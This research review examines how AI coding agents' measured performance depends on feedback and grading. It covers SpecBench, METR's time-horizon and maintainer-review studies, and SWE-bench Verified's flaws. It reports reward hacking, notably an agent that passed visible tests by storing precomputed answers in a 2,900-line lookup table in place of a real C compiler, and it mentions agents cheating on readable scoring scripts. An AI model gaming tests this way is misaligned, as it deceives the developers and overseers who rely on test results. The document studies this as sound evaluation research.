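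His own trials suggest this condition matters. He ran agents on two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years, and judged that they did roughly 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, the agents' program matched or nearly matched a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. Code quality was low in both projects.

Greenblatt also had agents try to improve a piece of AI research software that was already well optimized. The result was again easy to check, but the agents made only as much progress as he estimated a person would make in between a few days and a little over a week. They mostly made small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them. The comparison is informal, because Greenblatt estimated the human times himself and well-optimized software leaves less room for improvement.

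The agents had some human help on the software projects. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance, much of which he could reuse. He also had to remind the agents of their priorities and tell them to keep going when they stopped too early. He thought 15 minutes of human advice per day would have helped considerably. An agent can learn from tests that something is broken, but not necessarily what to work on next or when a program is good enough.

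### Three levels of checking

Cheap checks help agents in two ways, according to Greenblatt. AI companies can use them to reward good attempts in training, and an agent can use them to correct its work on the job. He distinguishes three levels of task accordingly:

| Level | Can training reward good results automatically? | Can the agent readily check its work? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can check | Yes | Yes | Rebuild a program that the agent can run |
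| Only the trainer can check | Yes | No | Guess a hidden function when each query costs points |
| Hard for anyone to check | Not easily | No | Make the quarterly report better |

These examples are not Greenblatt's. He suspects that agents' performance drops much more from tasks they can check themselves to tasks only the trainer can check than it does from there to tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, performance depends more on whether the agent gets feedback while it works than on whether a company can automatically reward similar work in training.

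This is his impression, not an experimental result. To test it, the same agent would have to attempt tasks of equal length and similar content at each level. Its training would also have to be comparable across the levels, and outsiders rarely know what companies include in training.

### How large the difference might be

Greenblatt estimated that agents' 50% time horizons were about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's suite. He had previously expected a factor of about 4, and thought well over 100 was plausible. He also estimated that horizons on typical internal tasks at AI companies were 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's suite, and that this difference was not growing quickly.

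METR's time-horizon formula can turn these ratios into success rates. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on easily checked projects of a certain length, and its horizon on METR-style tasks is 20 times shorter. A METR-style task as long as one of those projects would be 4.3 doublings beyond that horizon. With METR's average slope of 0.6, the input to the sigmoid is −2.6, which gives a success rate of about 7%. A ratio of 4 would give 23%, and a ratio of 100 would give 2%.

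The difference between METR's tasks and internal company tasks is much smaller. If an agent succeeds at half of METR-style tasks of a given length, and its horizon is 2.5 times shorter on company tasks, it would succeed at about 31% of company tasks of that length.

These figures illustrate Greenblatt's ratios and are not measured success rates. They depend on the slope, which may be different for easily checked projects. Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026, agents would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on these projects but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. A 50% horizon of two working years and a 90% horizon of two working days would imply a slope of about 0.28, less than half of METR's average. Success would then depend much less on a project's length and more on its other properties.

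Opus 4.6's success in rebuilding gotree in the April trials gives a rough idea of whether a large ratio is plausible. The model's estimated horizon on METR's suite was about 12 hours. With that horizon and the average slope, the formula gives it a 16% chance of success if gotree takes a person two 40-hour weeks, and a 3% chance if it takes 17 weeks. With a horizon 20 times longer, or 240 hours, these chances rise to 72% and 29%. One success can't establish the ratio, but Opus 4.6 also rebuilt almost every other program in the benchmark up to gotree's size, which would be surprising if its horizon on such tasks were only 12 hours.

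The ratios also describe the models of early 2026. In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reported that models were still weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, but that report does not show whether the factor of 20 still holds.

### Objections to the estimate

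A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that some projects that would take one person months could be split among a large team, with each person working for only a few days. In a rebuilding task, a newcomer could pick one failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, fix the code and check that nothing else broke. Another newcomer could then take the next test. If the whole program could be finished this way, the project is closer to a long list of short tasks than to one long task.

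The commenter proposed measuring difficulty by how long each member of such a team would need to work on the project. By this measure, the agents' horizon on Greenblatt's examples might be a few days or a week instead of months or years. The commenter expected a team working this way to write code that was hard to maintain and to make many mistakes that the tests didn't cover. The commenter thought agents showed roughly the same pattern.

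Greenblatt broadly agreed, but said that he was comparing agents and people at similar cost, not assuming unlimited labour. He added that an agent that can finish months of work in small pieces may be very useful even if no single piece is long. The objection doesn't make the finished programs less impressive, but it does make rebuilding gotree weak evidence that an agent could handle an equally long project that people can't easily divide, such as designing a new system whose parts all depend on one another.

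Training could also explain part of the difference. Vetto points out that rebuilding tasks make good training material because their many tests can reward partial progress. Agents may therefore do well partly because companies trained them on similar work. The commenter thought that, for the longest examples, the ease of dividing the work mattered more than training. Greenblatt's estimate includes both effects and the benefit of runtime feedback without separating them. He also notes that many of the tasks still unsolved in METR's suite aren't typical software work, so the two groups of tasks differ in that way too.

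Greenblatt did not say what his own large projects were, so other researchers cannot repeat them. He also relied on unpublished results from METR and Epoch AI. Similar results have since been published in MirrorCode, but they are not an independent test of his estimate because he already knew of some of them when he made it. In *MirrorCode*, METR's announcement of the project, Rein (2026) makes the more modest claim that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks.

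Another of his examples, a C compiler written by Claude, is public. It has 186,000 lines of code and passes a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. Greenblatt describes the compiler as almost entirely autonomous work, but *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude built it under continuous human supervision. Either way, its developers had an unusually thorough set of tests to work against.

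### When the tests leave something out

Tests can give clear feedback and still miss much of what a user needs. Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI designed SpecBench to measure this problem. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small program that reads structured data to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

An agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, each of which checks a single feature. The held-out tests combine these features. In the database task, for instance, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might require all three in one query. According to the specification, people will use the features together, so the held-out tests add no new requirements. For each task, the researchers have a reference program that passes every test, so a perfect score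 is possible.

The gap is the share of visible tests a program passes minus the share of held-out tests it passes. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 50% of the held-out ones has a gap of 45 percentage points. Its developer would see an almost perfect report, although the program fails half of the more realistic held-out tests.

The study included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2-Codex, and models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. All came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests were lower and varied much more. For Opus 4.6, the average gap between the two scores was about 43 to 48 points, depending on how the scaffold chose which version of the program to develop further.

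Gaps tended to be larger for larger programs. Each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program raised the 90th percentile of the gap by about 27 points. The largest gap among programs under 10,000 lines was 21 points, but some programs over 25,000 lines had gaps of 100 points. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so some small programs had large gaps and some large ones were fairly easy to divide into parts. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps on average, but no model eliminated them.

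### What the gap measures

Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without doing what the test was meant to check. Three programs from their experiments show how different the causes can be:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Genuine C compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
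| Database with a separate routine for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 points |

The agent clearly cheated on the first compiler. It used an existing compiler to work out the correct output for each visible test, then stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Earlier in the run it had written a genuine compiler, but the scaffold selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. The feedback was clear, but following it led to a program that could not compile anything new.

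The database was a more typical failure. Each of its routines worked on its own, but they didn't share information, so the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate, and that deliberate exploits were rare. Mistakes like this one accounted for much more of the gap than deliberate exploits did.

Some gap could arise even if an agent made an honest effort on every feature. Suppose each feature works in 90% of situations, but the visible tests happen to cover only those situations, so the program passes them all. If a held-out test uses four features in ways the agent never checked, and their faults are independent, the program has a 0.9^4, or about 66%, chance of passing. The 34-point gap would come from ordinary bugs that the visible tests missed. A large gap therefore shows that the visible tests are a poor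 guide to whether the program works, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent tried to exploit them.

### Adding more feedback

Zhao and colleagues found that the gap did not reliably close as agents revised their programs, and that the largest gaps often grew. An agent that keeps repairing its code will eventually fix most of the faults that the tests detect, but it has no comparable signal for the faults they can't detect.

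The runs cost much less than MirrorCode's, averaging about $3 for Opus 4.6 and $51 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and the search typically finished in two to four hours. A larger budget might have let agents rebuild a poor design from scratch, so the results show only that more searching did not consistently help within these limits.

The researchers also gave agents extra visible tests that combined several features, while keeping the held-out tests the same. This is close to a direct experiment on runtime feedback. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 in the database task, grew by 25 points in the C compiler task, and barely changed in several others.

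Zhao and colleagues suggest that better tests help when an agent can fix a problem but doesn't know about it. The database agent could apparently make its features work together once a test showed that they did not. The compiler was harder because its parts were closely connected and the changes needed to pass one test could conflict with those needed for another.

The held-out score alone would show more directly whether the extra tests improved the program, because the gap between visible and held-out scores can shrink without any improvement. Suppose a program passes 100% of the original visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones. If the new visible tests are harder and the program passes only 80% of them, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20 while the held-out score stays at 60%.

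The agents were free to write combined tests themselves, since the specification required the features to work together. Greenblatt's method relies on agents doing this well, and his scaffold and instructions were more elaborate than a basic set-up. In MirrorCode, an agent that thinks of a new combination can run it on the original program and see the correct output. In SpecBench, it generally has to work out the correct output from the written specification, so it may make the same mistake in the test as in the code.

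## A 2026 test of some twenty-five task properties that found little pattern

Greenblatt's hypothesis about easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas rests largely on his own trials. METR's task suite allows a more systematic test, because some of its tasks let agents check their work freely and others do not. In June 2026 a researcher published such a test on the forum LessWrong, covering about 25 task properties, many related to feedback. Almost none clearly predicted whether agents would do better or worse on a task than its length suggested.

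### How the study worked

The researcher used tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench and left out METR's shortest tasks, which recent agents nearly always solve. To label the tasks, the researcher placed GPT-5.4 inside each task's environment with the same tools an agent would have. GPT-5.4 explored the files, read any scoring code it could find, and answered yes or no for each property, with reasons and a confidence rating. The researcher refined the questions on a small subset of tasks before running the full analysis.

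The outcome was the excess success rate, averaged over OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If a task's length predicts success rates of 60, 70, 60 and 70% for the four models, and they achieve 40, 70, 40 and 50%, the task's average excess is −15 percentage points. Tasks with a property that makes them easier for agents should have a higher excess.

The task properties had plenty of variation to explain. According to *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty that METR's 80% time horizons overstate what agents can do by roughly a factor of ten.

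### Nine questions about feedback

METR's 2025 list had one question about whether the agent had a ready-made way to check its work. The new study covered checking in much more detail, as well as how easily an agent could use what it learned.

| Property | A task gets a yes if ... |
|---|---|
| Scoring tool | the agent can run a supplied scorer cheaply and as often as it likes |
| Exact score | the agent can find its exact score cheaply and without limit, even if it has to write the scorer itself |
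| Good proxy | the agent can at least estimate its score on a scale, for example with practice problems it has collected |
| Known pass mark | the agent can reliably tell before submitting whether its solution will pass |
| Quality check | the agent can reliably tell how well its solution is doing, even if it doesn't know the pass mark |
| Diagnostic messages | the agent gets useful details beyond a score, such as error messages |
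| Easy reset | no mistake is hard to recover from |
| No backtracking | the agent is unlikely to have to abandon a partly working solution for a different approach |
| Fine-grained scoring | the score can rise in small increments |

An agent guessing the password to a locked file, with unlimited tries, can tell at once whether a guess works, so the task gets a yes for "known pass mark". But a wrong guess doesn't show whether the agent is getting closer, so the task gets a no for "good proxy". An agent making a program faster gets much more guidance because it can measure each small gain.

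Other questions concerned new ideas, similarity to training tasks and whether people could divide up the work. One was whether the longest part of a task would take an expert less than 5% of the total time. This raises nearly the same point as the objection that rebuilding a large program is a long list of short tasks.

### Combining the properties

Greenblatt's hypothesis requires several conditions at once, so the researcher also built composite properties from the simple ones.

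| Composite | Rule |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step improvement | good proxy **and** no backtracking **and** fine-grained scoring |
| Checkable without new ideas | good proxy **and** no need for ideas that are missing from the internet and the task's materials |
| Greenblatt's full condition | checkable without new ideas **and** purely software engineering |
| Improvement by known methods | step-by-step improvement **and** only known approaches needed |
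| Improvement by known methods, or routine | the previous composite **or** a routine task with an obvious solution |
| Check and retry | known pass mark **and** easy reset |

For example, the RE-Bench task in which an agent builds a scaffold for GPT-3.5 is rated "no" for exact score because the scoring problems are held out, but "yes" for good proxy because the agent can try its scaffold on practice problems. The hidden-function puzzle with costly probes is rated "no" for exact score, good proxy and easy reset.

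These rules lose some information, because a task that meets two of the three conditions for step-by-step improvement gets the same "no" as one that meets none. If partial feedback is also useful, the rules make the two groups more alike and the composite less informative.

### The results

Before running the full analysis, the researcher named the three properties that seemed most promising, including "checkable without new ideas" and "improvement by known methods, or routine". All three had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect was in the wrong direction.

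The researcher measured how each property related to the excess success rate in three ways: the correlation between the two, the difference in average excess between tasks with and without the property, and how well the property predicted whether agents would beat or miss expectations. The third measure left out tasks on which agents did about as well as expected.

Only one property in a wider set, also chosen in advance, had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. That property was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, and its effect was barely significant on one of the three measures.

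If 25 independent tests each have a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 72%. The study therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each property by dividing the 5% by the number of tests.

The correction is stricter than necessary when properties overlap, as these do. But few properties would have been significant without it, and some of those pointed in the opposite direction from expected.

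The one partial success supports only the part of Greenblatt's hypothesis about new ideas, not the part about feedback. Even that support is weak, because GPT-5.4 had to judge whether an agent already knows the approaches a task requires, which is very close to judging whether an agent could do the task at all.

### What size of effect the study could detect

METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, of which 157 come from HCAST and 5 from RE-Bench. Suppose a study uses all 162 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, half of them have a given property, and the excess success rate has a standard deviation of 35 points. The 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two halves would then extend about 9 points either way. After correcting for 25 tests, the observed difference would have to exceed about 16 points to be significant. If only 16 tasks had the property, the threshold would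 be about 27 points.

The real margins are probably wider, because the suite contains families of similar tasks, which are not fully independent evidence. A moderate effect of feedback could therefore easily go undetected.

The test would be more likely to detect a very large effect. If agents' horizons were 20 times longer on easily checked tasks than on other tasks, METR's formula would imply a gap in success rate of more than 40 percentage points for tasks near the longer horizon. The null result is evidence against a gap that large within the suite, provided the labels are reasonably accurate and the suite has enough long tasks of both kinds.

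Short tasks reveal less about the effect of feedback, because strong models already solve most of them. In METR's March 2026 analysis, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, so the formula predicts more than 80% success on shorter tasks. Even perfect feedback could raise that by less than 20 percentage points.

### A narrow range of tasks

The researcher's leading explanation for the null result is that METR's tasks are too alike. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade all of them.

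Suppose tasks were ranked by their feedback on a ten-step scale, from a complete set of tests to a reader's verdict weeks later, and agents' success fell by 5 points with each step. Success would then fall by 45 points from the first step to the last. If METR's tasks occupied only three neighbouring steps, they would differ by at most 10 points, which the study could easily miss.

The suite also leaves out much of what makes feedback difficult at work. Its tasks are self-contained, and none involves a multi-turn conversation with a person, as Kwa pointed out in his January post for METR. The data therefore don't cover cases where an agent has to ask a manager for comments or wait for a customer's reaction.

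The tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November cover a wider range. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. This result is much starker than anything in the June study. But the task differs from ordinary coding in its subject, its need for new ideas and its grading as well as its feedback, so we can't tell which difference caused the failure.

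The narrow range is a less convincing explanation for one part of the null result. Greenblatt expected the largest drop in performance between tasks that agents can check themselves and tasks that only a trainer can check. Both kinds can have automatic grading, and METR's suite contains both. If the drop is large, the test should have shown some sign of it, unless the suite has too few tasks of one kind or GPT-5.4 often confused the two kinds.

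There may be a pattern among four RE-Bench tasks in the suite, in which the agent tries to improve a measurable result. Opus 4.6 did far better on these than Opus 4.5. On the GPT-3.5 scaffold task, for example, success rose from 25% to 100%. METR noted that Opus 4.6 seemed particularly good at optimization in general, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the suite's public tasks. But four tasks are very few, and the June study averaged four models, so a strength unique to Opus 4.6 would count for only a quarter of the outcome.

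### Errors in the data

The researcher checked a few of GPT-5.4's labels and found them reasonable, but did not always know the tasks well enough to be confident. GPT-5.4 could not consult reference solutions, which would have helped it judge how much new thinking a task required. If it mislabeled a random 20% of tasks, and half the tasks really had the property, a true difference of 10 points between tasks with and without the property would shrink to 6.

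An attempt scores zero if the agent cheats, even if the agent could have solved the task honestly. This could hide a benefit of feedback, because a scoring script that an agent can read may also be easier to exploit. For example, if an agent would honestly solve 80% of such tasks but cheats on a random tenth of its attempts, its recorded success rate falls to 72%. The study does not report how often agents cheated.

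METR's estimates of task length are even less precise than times from single human attempts. METR calculated that 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. For a task at an agent's horizon, a fourfold error would shift the predicted success rate by about 27 percentage points. Random errors in the estimates make every task property look less informative than it is.

Systematic errors could bias the results in either direction. ErnestScribbler suggested that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. If those tasks also had poor feedback, the human times recorded for them would be too short, and poor feedback would appear to lower agents' performance more than it did.

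Fithian's finding about tasks of 2 to 30 minutes means that the standard formula for predicting results from task length is inaccurate at some lengths. This would distort the comparison if a property were more common at those lengths. However, METR found that the usual logistic curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks about as well as most alternatives. The researcher also tried adjusting each task's excess for expected chance variation, and the results barely changed.

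The excess success rate also leaves out part of the benefit of good feedback, because feedback speeds people up too and the prediction from human time already includes that effect. The study therefore examined whether the properties help agents more than they help people, and a null result doesn't mean that an agent would do just as well without tests to run.

The researcher still thinks agents have uneven abilities within METR's suite. After reading transcripts, the researcher guessed that agents do best when a task resembles their training or lets them improve a solution step by step, though they can do well on routine tasks without such gradual improvement. If so, several overlapping properties matter, and no single one describes the pattern well. This is plausible, but the statistics do not confirm it.

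### Compatibility with the 2025 result

The new study is consistent with METR's 2025 regression, in which each extra sign of messiness went with a success rate about 8 points lower. In the example with 162 tasks, a property with a true effect of 8 points would reach the 16-point threshold less than one time in ten. The 2025 analysis added up sixteen properties, and small effects that are hard to detect separately can be detectable when added together.

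The two lists also measure different things. METR's score includes opponents, changing environments and whether a task comes from real life, any of which could have contributed to the slope even if feedback did not. People labelled METR's tasks in 2025, and the models studied then were much weaker, so newer models may have overcome some of the difficulties that produced the original slope.

### Varying the feedback within a task

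A better study would compare versions of the same task. In one version, the agent could see which tests failed and why. In others, it would see only the share of tests it had passed, only whether it had passed them all, or nothing. The agent's instructions, computing budget and final held-out tests would stay the same. Zhao and colleagues came close to this design when they gave agents extra visible tests.

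If the same agent attempts two versions of each task that differ in feedback, there is no need to predict its success from human time, and differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out. With 40 tasks, eight attempts at each version and success rates near 50%, the average difference between versions would have a margin of error of about 6 or 7 percentage points at 90% confidence. This is more precise than the example with 162 tasks, although the margin would grow if feedback helped much more on some tasks than on others.

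The researchers could separately limit the number of checks or prevent the agent from resetting its workspace. They could also include work that a program can't grade, such as a written report. Some agents would receive a reader's comments on each draft and others would not, and a separate panel would grade the final reports without knowing which agents had received comments. People could attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, to show whether agents depend on the feedback more than people do.

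## Code that passes its tests but would not be merged

SpecBench compared two sets of tests, while two METR studies compared tests with human review. METR asked reviewers whether a software project could accept code that an agent had written. Each study graded the same code both ways, so any difference between the scores comes from the grading.

In an open-source project, anyone can propose a change to the code, called a patch. A maintainer reads the patch and either merges it, which makes it part of the project, or asks for changes.

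### A slowdown that benchmarks did not predict

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took about 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

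This was puzzling because benchmark results suggested that AI should have helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and many tasks in the trial took people about that long. METR suspected that part of the reason was the benchmarks' automatic grading, which leaves out much of what maintainers require.

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, tested this idea on 18 issues from two projects in the trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue in a basic scaffold, and METR graded the results with hidden tests from the original human patches.

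One issue asked for a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that a family emoji counts as one character even though a computer stores it as several. The human author's 26 tests could show whether the function cut text in the right places, but not whether the agent had documented it or written adequate tests of its own.

The agent passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. This is close to the 44% that METR's time-horizon formula predicts for a 1.3-hour task and a one-hour horizon. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches and judged that none could be merged as it stood. They looked for five types of failure:

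| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 64% | 50% |

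Every patch had at least three of these problems. Apart from errors in core functionality, the problems were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in those that failed.

Each problem might be easy to fix, but a patch has to avoid all of them to be merged. If an agent had an independent 70% chance of meeting each of the four requirements other than core functionality, it would meet all four 24% of the time.

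Lack of feedback can't fully explain these failures. A program can detect most formatting errors, and an agent can easily see whether it has written any documentation. The agent could probably have found such problems by looking for them. Maintainability is harder to check because it depends on who will work on the code later.

The sample was very small. Even if reviewers normally accepted half of the patches that pass their tests, they would reject every patch in a sample of four about 6% of the time. Both projects are also large and mature, with stricter standards than many other software projects.

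### How much of the slowdown review can explain

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four test-passing patches mergeable, and 42 minutes on average across all 15 patches. The original work took an average of 78 minutes by hand, so repairing an agent's patch would take about half as long as doing the whole job.

For the job to take 19% longer than by hand, the developer would have to spend another 51 minutes giving instructions, waiting and reading the agent's code. That is possible, but repair time alone does not explain the slowdown. The comparison is rough, because METR's researchers estimated the repair times and developers in the trial could work with AI throughout a task.

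METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with a confidence interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some developers.

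METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot from November 2026 in which every participant used AI on the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because every participant had AI, the pilot can't show whether the original slowdown has reversed. The task is also easy to check, since the agent can time the script, so it leaves out the kind of judgement a maintainer makes.

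### A larger study with maintainers as reviewers

In March 2026, METR published a larger study using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the issue and the code from before the fix, and its patch must pass held-out tests. The benchmark had been one of the most widely used measures of AI coding ability.

METR recruited four active maintainers to review 296 AI patches covering 95 issues. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch, although they could sometimes have guessed from the style or recognized an old human patch.

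For the main results, the maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. This could understate the agents' performance if good patches sometimes failed the tests. In a side check of 27 issues, maintainers found only one where a valid patch had failed the tests, and correcting for this made little difference.

METR made the review more lenient by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones. In the August study, all four patches that passed had inadequate tests, so requiring adequate tests might have led to many more rejections. On the other hand, the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks and had to rely on METR's assurance that the patches had passed a set of tests.

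### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough to merge. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them.

METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by the 68% acceptance rate for human patches. If maintainers accepted an agent's patches for 34% of issues, its adjusted score would be 34 / 68 = 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because every human patch passed the tests.

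After this adjustment, agents scored 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these two gaps imply the following averages for the five models:

| Measure | Average share of issues |
|---|---|
| Patch passed the tests | About 58% |
| Maintainer accepted the patch | About 23% |
| Maintainer accepted the patch, adjusted for human patches | About 33% |

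METR's summary is that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. The 68% rate for human patches is also imprecise. It is based on only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap is probably real, but its size is less certain than METR's standard error suggests, because the standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the human rate.

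Maintainers also rated how far each patch had progressed towards being mergeable. METR repeated the analysis, counting a patch as a success if it was rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores. Maintainers rejecting nearly finished work over small details therefore does not fully explain the agents' low scores.

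Time horizons also depend heavily on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by tests and about 8 minutes when graded by maintainers. The exact figures are uncertain because the benchmark's issues vary little in length, but METR found strong evidence that grading by tests greatly overstates the horizon.

### Why maintainers rejected the patches

When maintainers rejected a patch, their main reason was that it didn't fix the issue, broke other code, or contained poor-quality code. How often they gave each reason varied by model.

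Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its patches passed without properly fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed them but had quality problems only, so the share maintainers accepted barely rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

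If a patch passes the tests without fixing the issue, the tests are incomplete. Someone could write a better test, which an agent could use to correct the mistake. Quality problems such as wordy code or an unusual design are harder to test for, although clearer instructions might prevent some of them.

### Whether the gap was widening

METR also estimated that test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates from older to newer models. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level.

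| Sample | Average gap, in points (standard error) | Growth of the gap, in points per year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

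The gap was clear in all three projects, but its trend was much less consistent. For scikit-learn, the gap was even estimated to be shrinking. Excluding GPT-5, the only model that was not the best available at its release, reduced the gap's estimated growth to 4.1 points a year. The standard error was 12.1, so the gap could have been growing quickly, shrinking quickly or not changing.

The percentage-point gap between the test pass rate and the maintainer acceptance rate can also widen when the quality of passing patches stays the same. Suppose maintainers always accept 60% of passing patches. An agent that passes the tests on 30% of issues would have patches accepted on 18%, a gap of 12 points. An agent that passes on 70% would have patches accepted on 42%, a gap of 28 points.

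METR's adjusted and unadjusted trends imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18, or about two-thirds as fast. That ratio is higher than the 58% of passing patches that maintainers accepted on average after the adjustment, so the newer models' passing patches may have been slightly better than the older ones'. The evidence is weak because there were only five models, but it counts against reading the wider gap as a decline in quality.

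### One attempt and no reply from the reviewer

METR does not interpret the gap as a fundamental limit on agents' abilities. Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to the review, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after a maintainer comments. METR thinks better prompting and a better scaffold could fix many of the remaining problems, such as failures to follow a project's standards. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

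METR suggests that a future study could compare how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch, including rounds of review. A maintainer's comments would give the agent feedback as it works, but unlike a test run, each round would take the maintainer's time.

Company data suggest that reviewing and fixing such code takes significant work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and estimated the effects of AI tools by comparing firms that adopted them at different times. AI coding agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

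This measures the quality of the agents' code only indirectly. Firms may have given agents different kinds of work, and reviewers may have become more careful knowing that AI was involved. But it fits METR's finding that code that passes its tests often still leaves work for a reviewer, and it covers ordinary companies as well as open-source projects.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, a few weeks before METR published its study, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that some tests rejected correct code and that models had seen some of the answers in training.

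Experienced engineers audited 138 issues that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these issues. For example, the tests for one issue required a function called "get_annotation", but the description did not give that name. An agent could solve the problem with a differently named function and still fail the tests.

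That amounts to about 82 faulty issues, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved all the remaining issues would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some issues or their original fixes from memory. This helps most when the description is incomplete, because the model may supply names or features that the tests require but the description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues that OpenAI had considered almost impossible from the description alone.

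The faulty tests may make METR's study overstate the gap, because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. The adjusted gap would fall from 24 points to about 15 if agents wrote working code for every issue with faulty tests, the tests always rejected it, and maintainers would have accepted it as often as they accepted other working patches. METR's own check suggests a much smaller effect, but it covered only 27 issues, which METR had not chosen at random.

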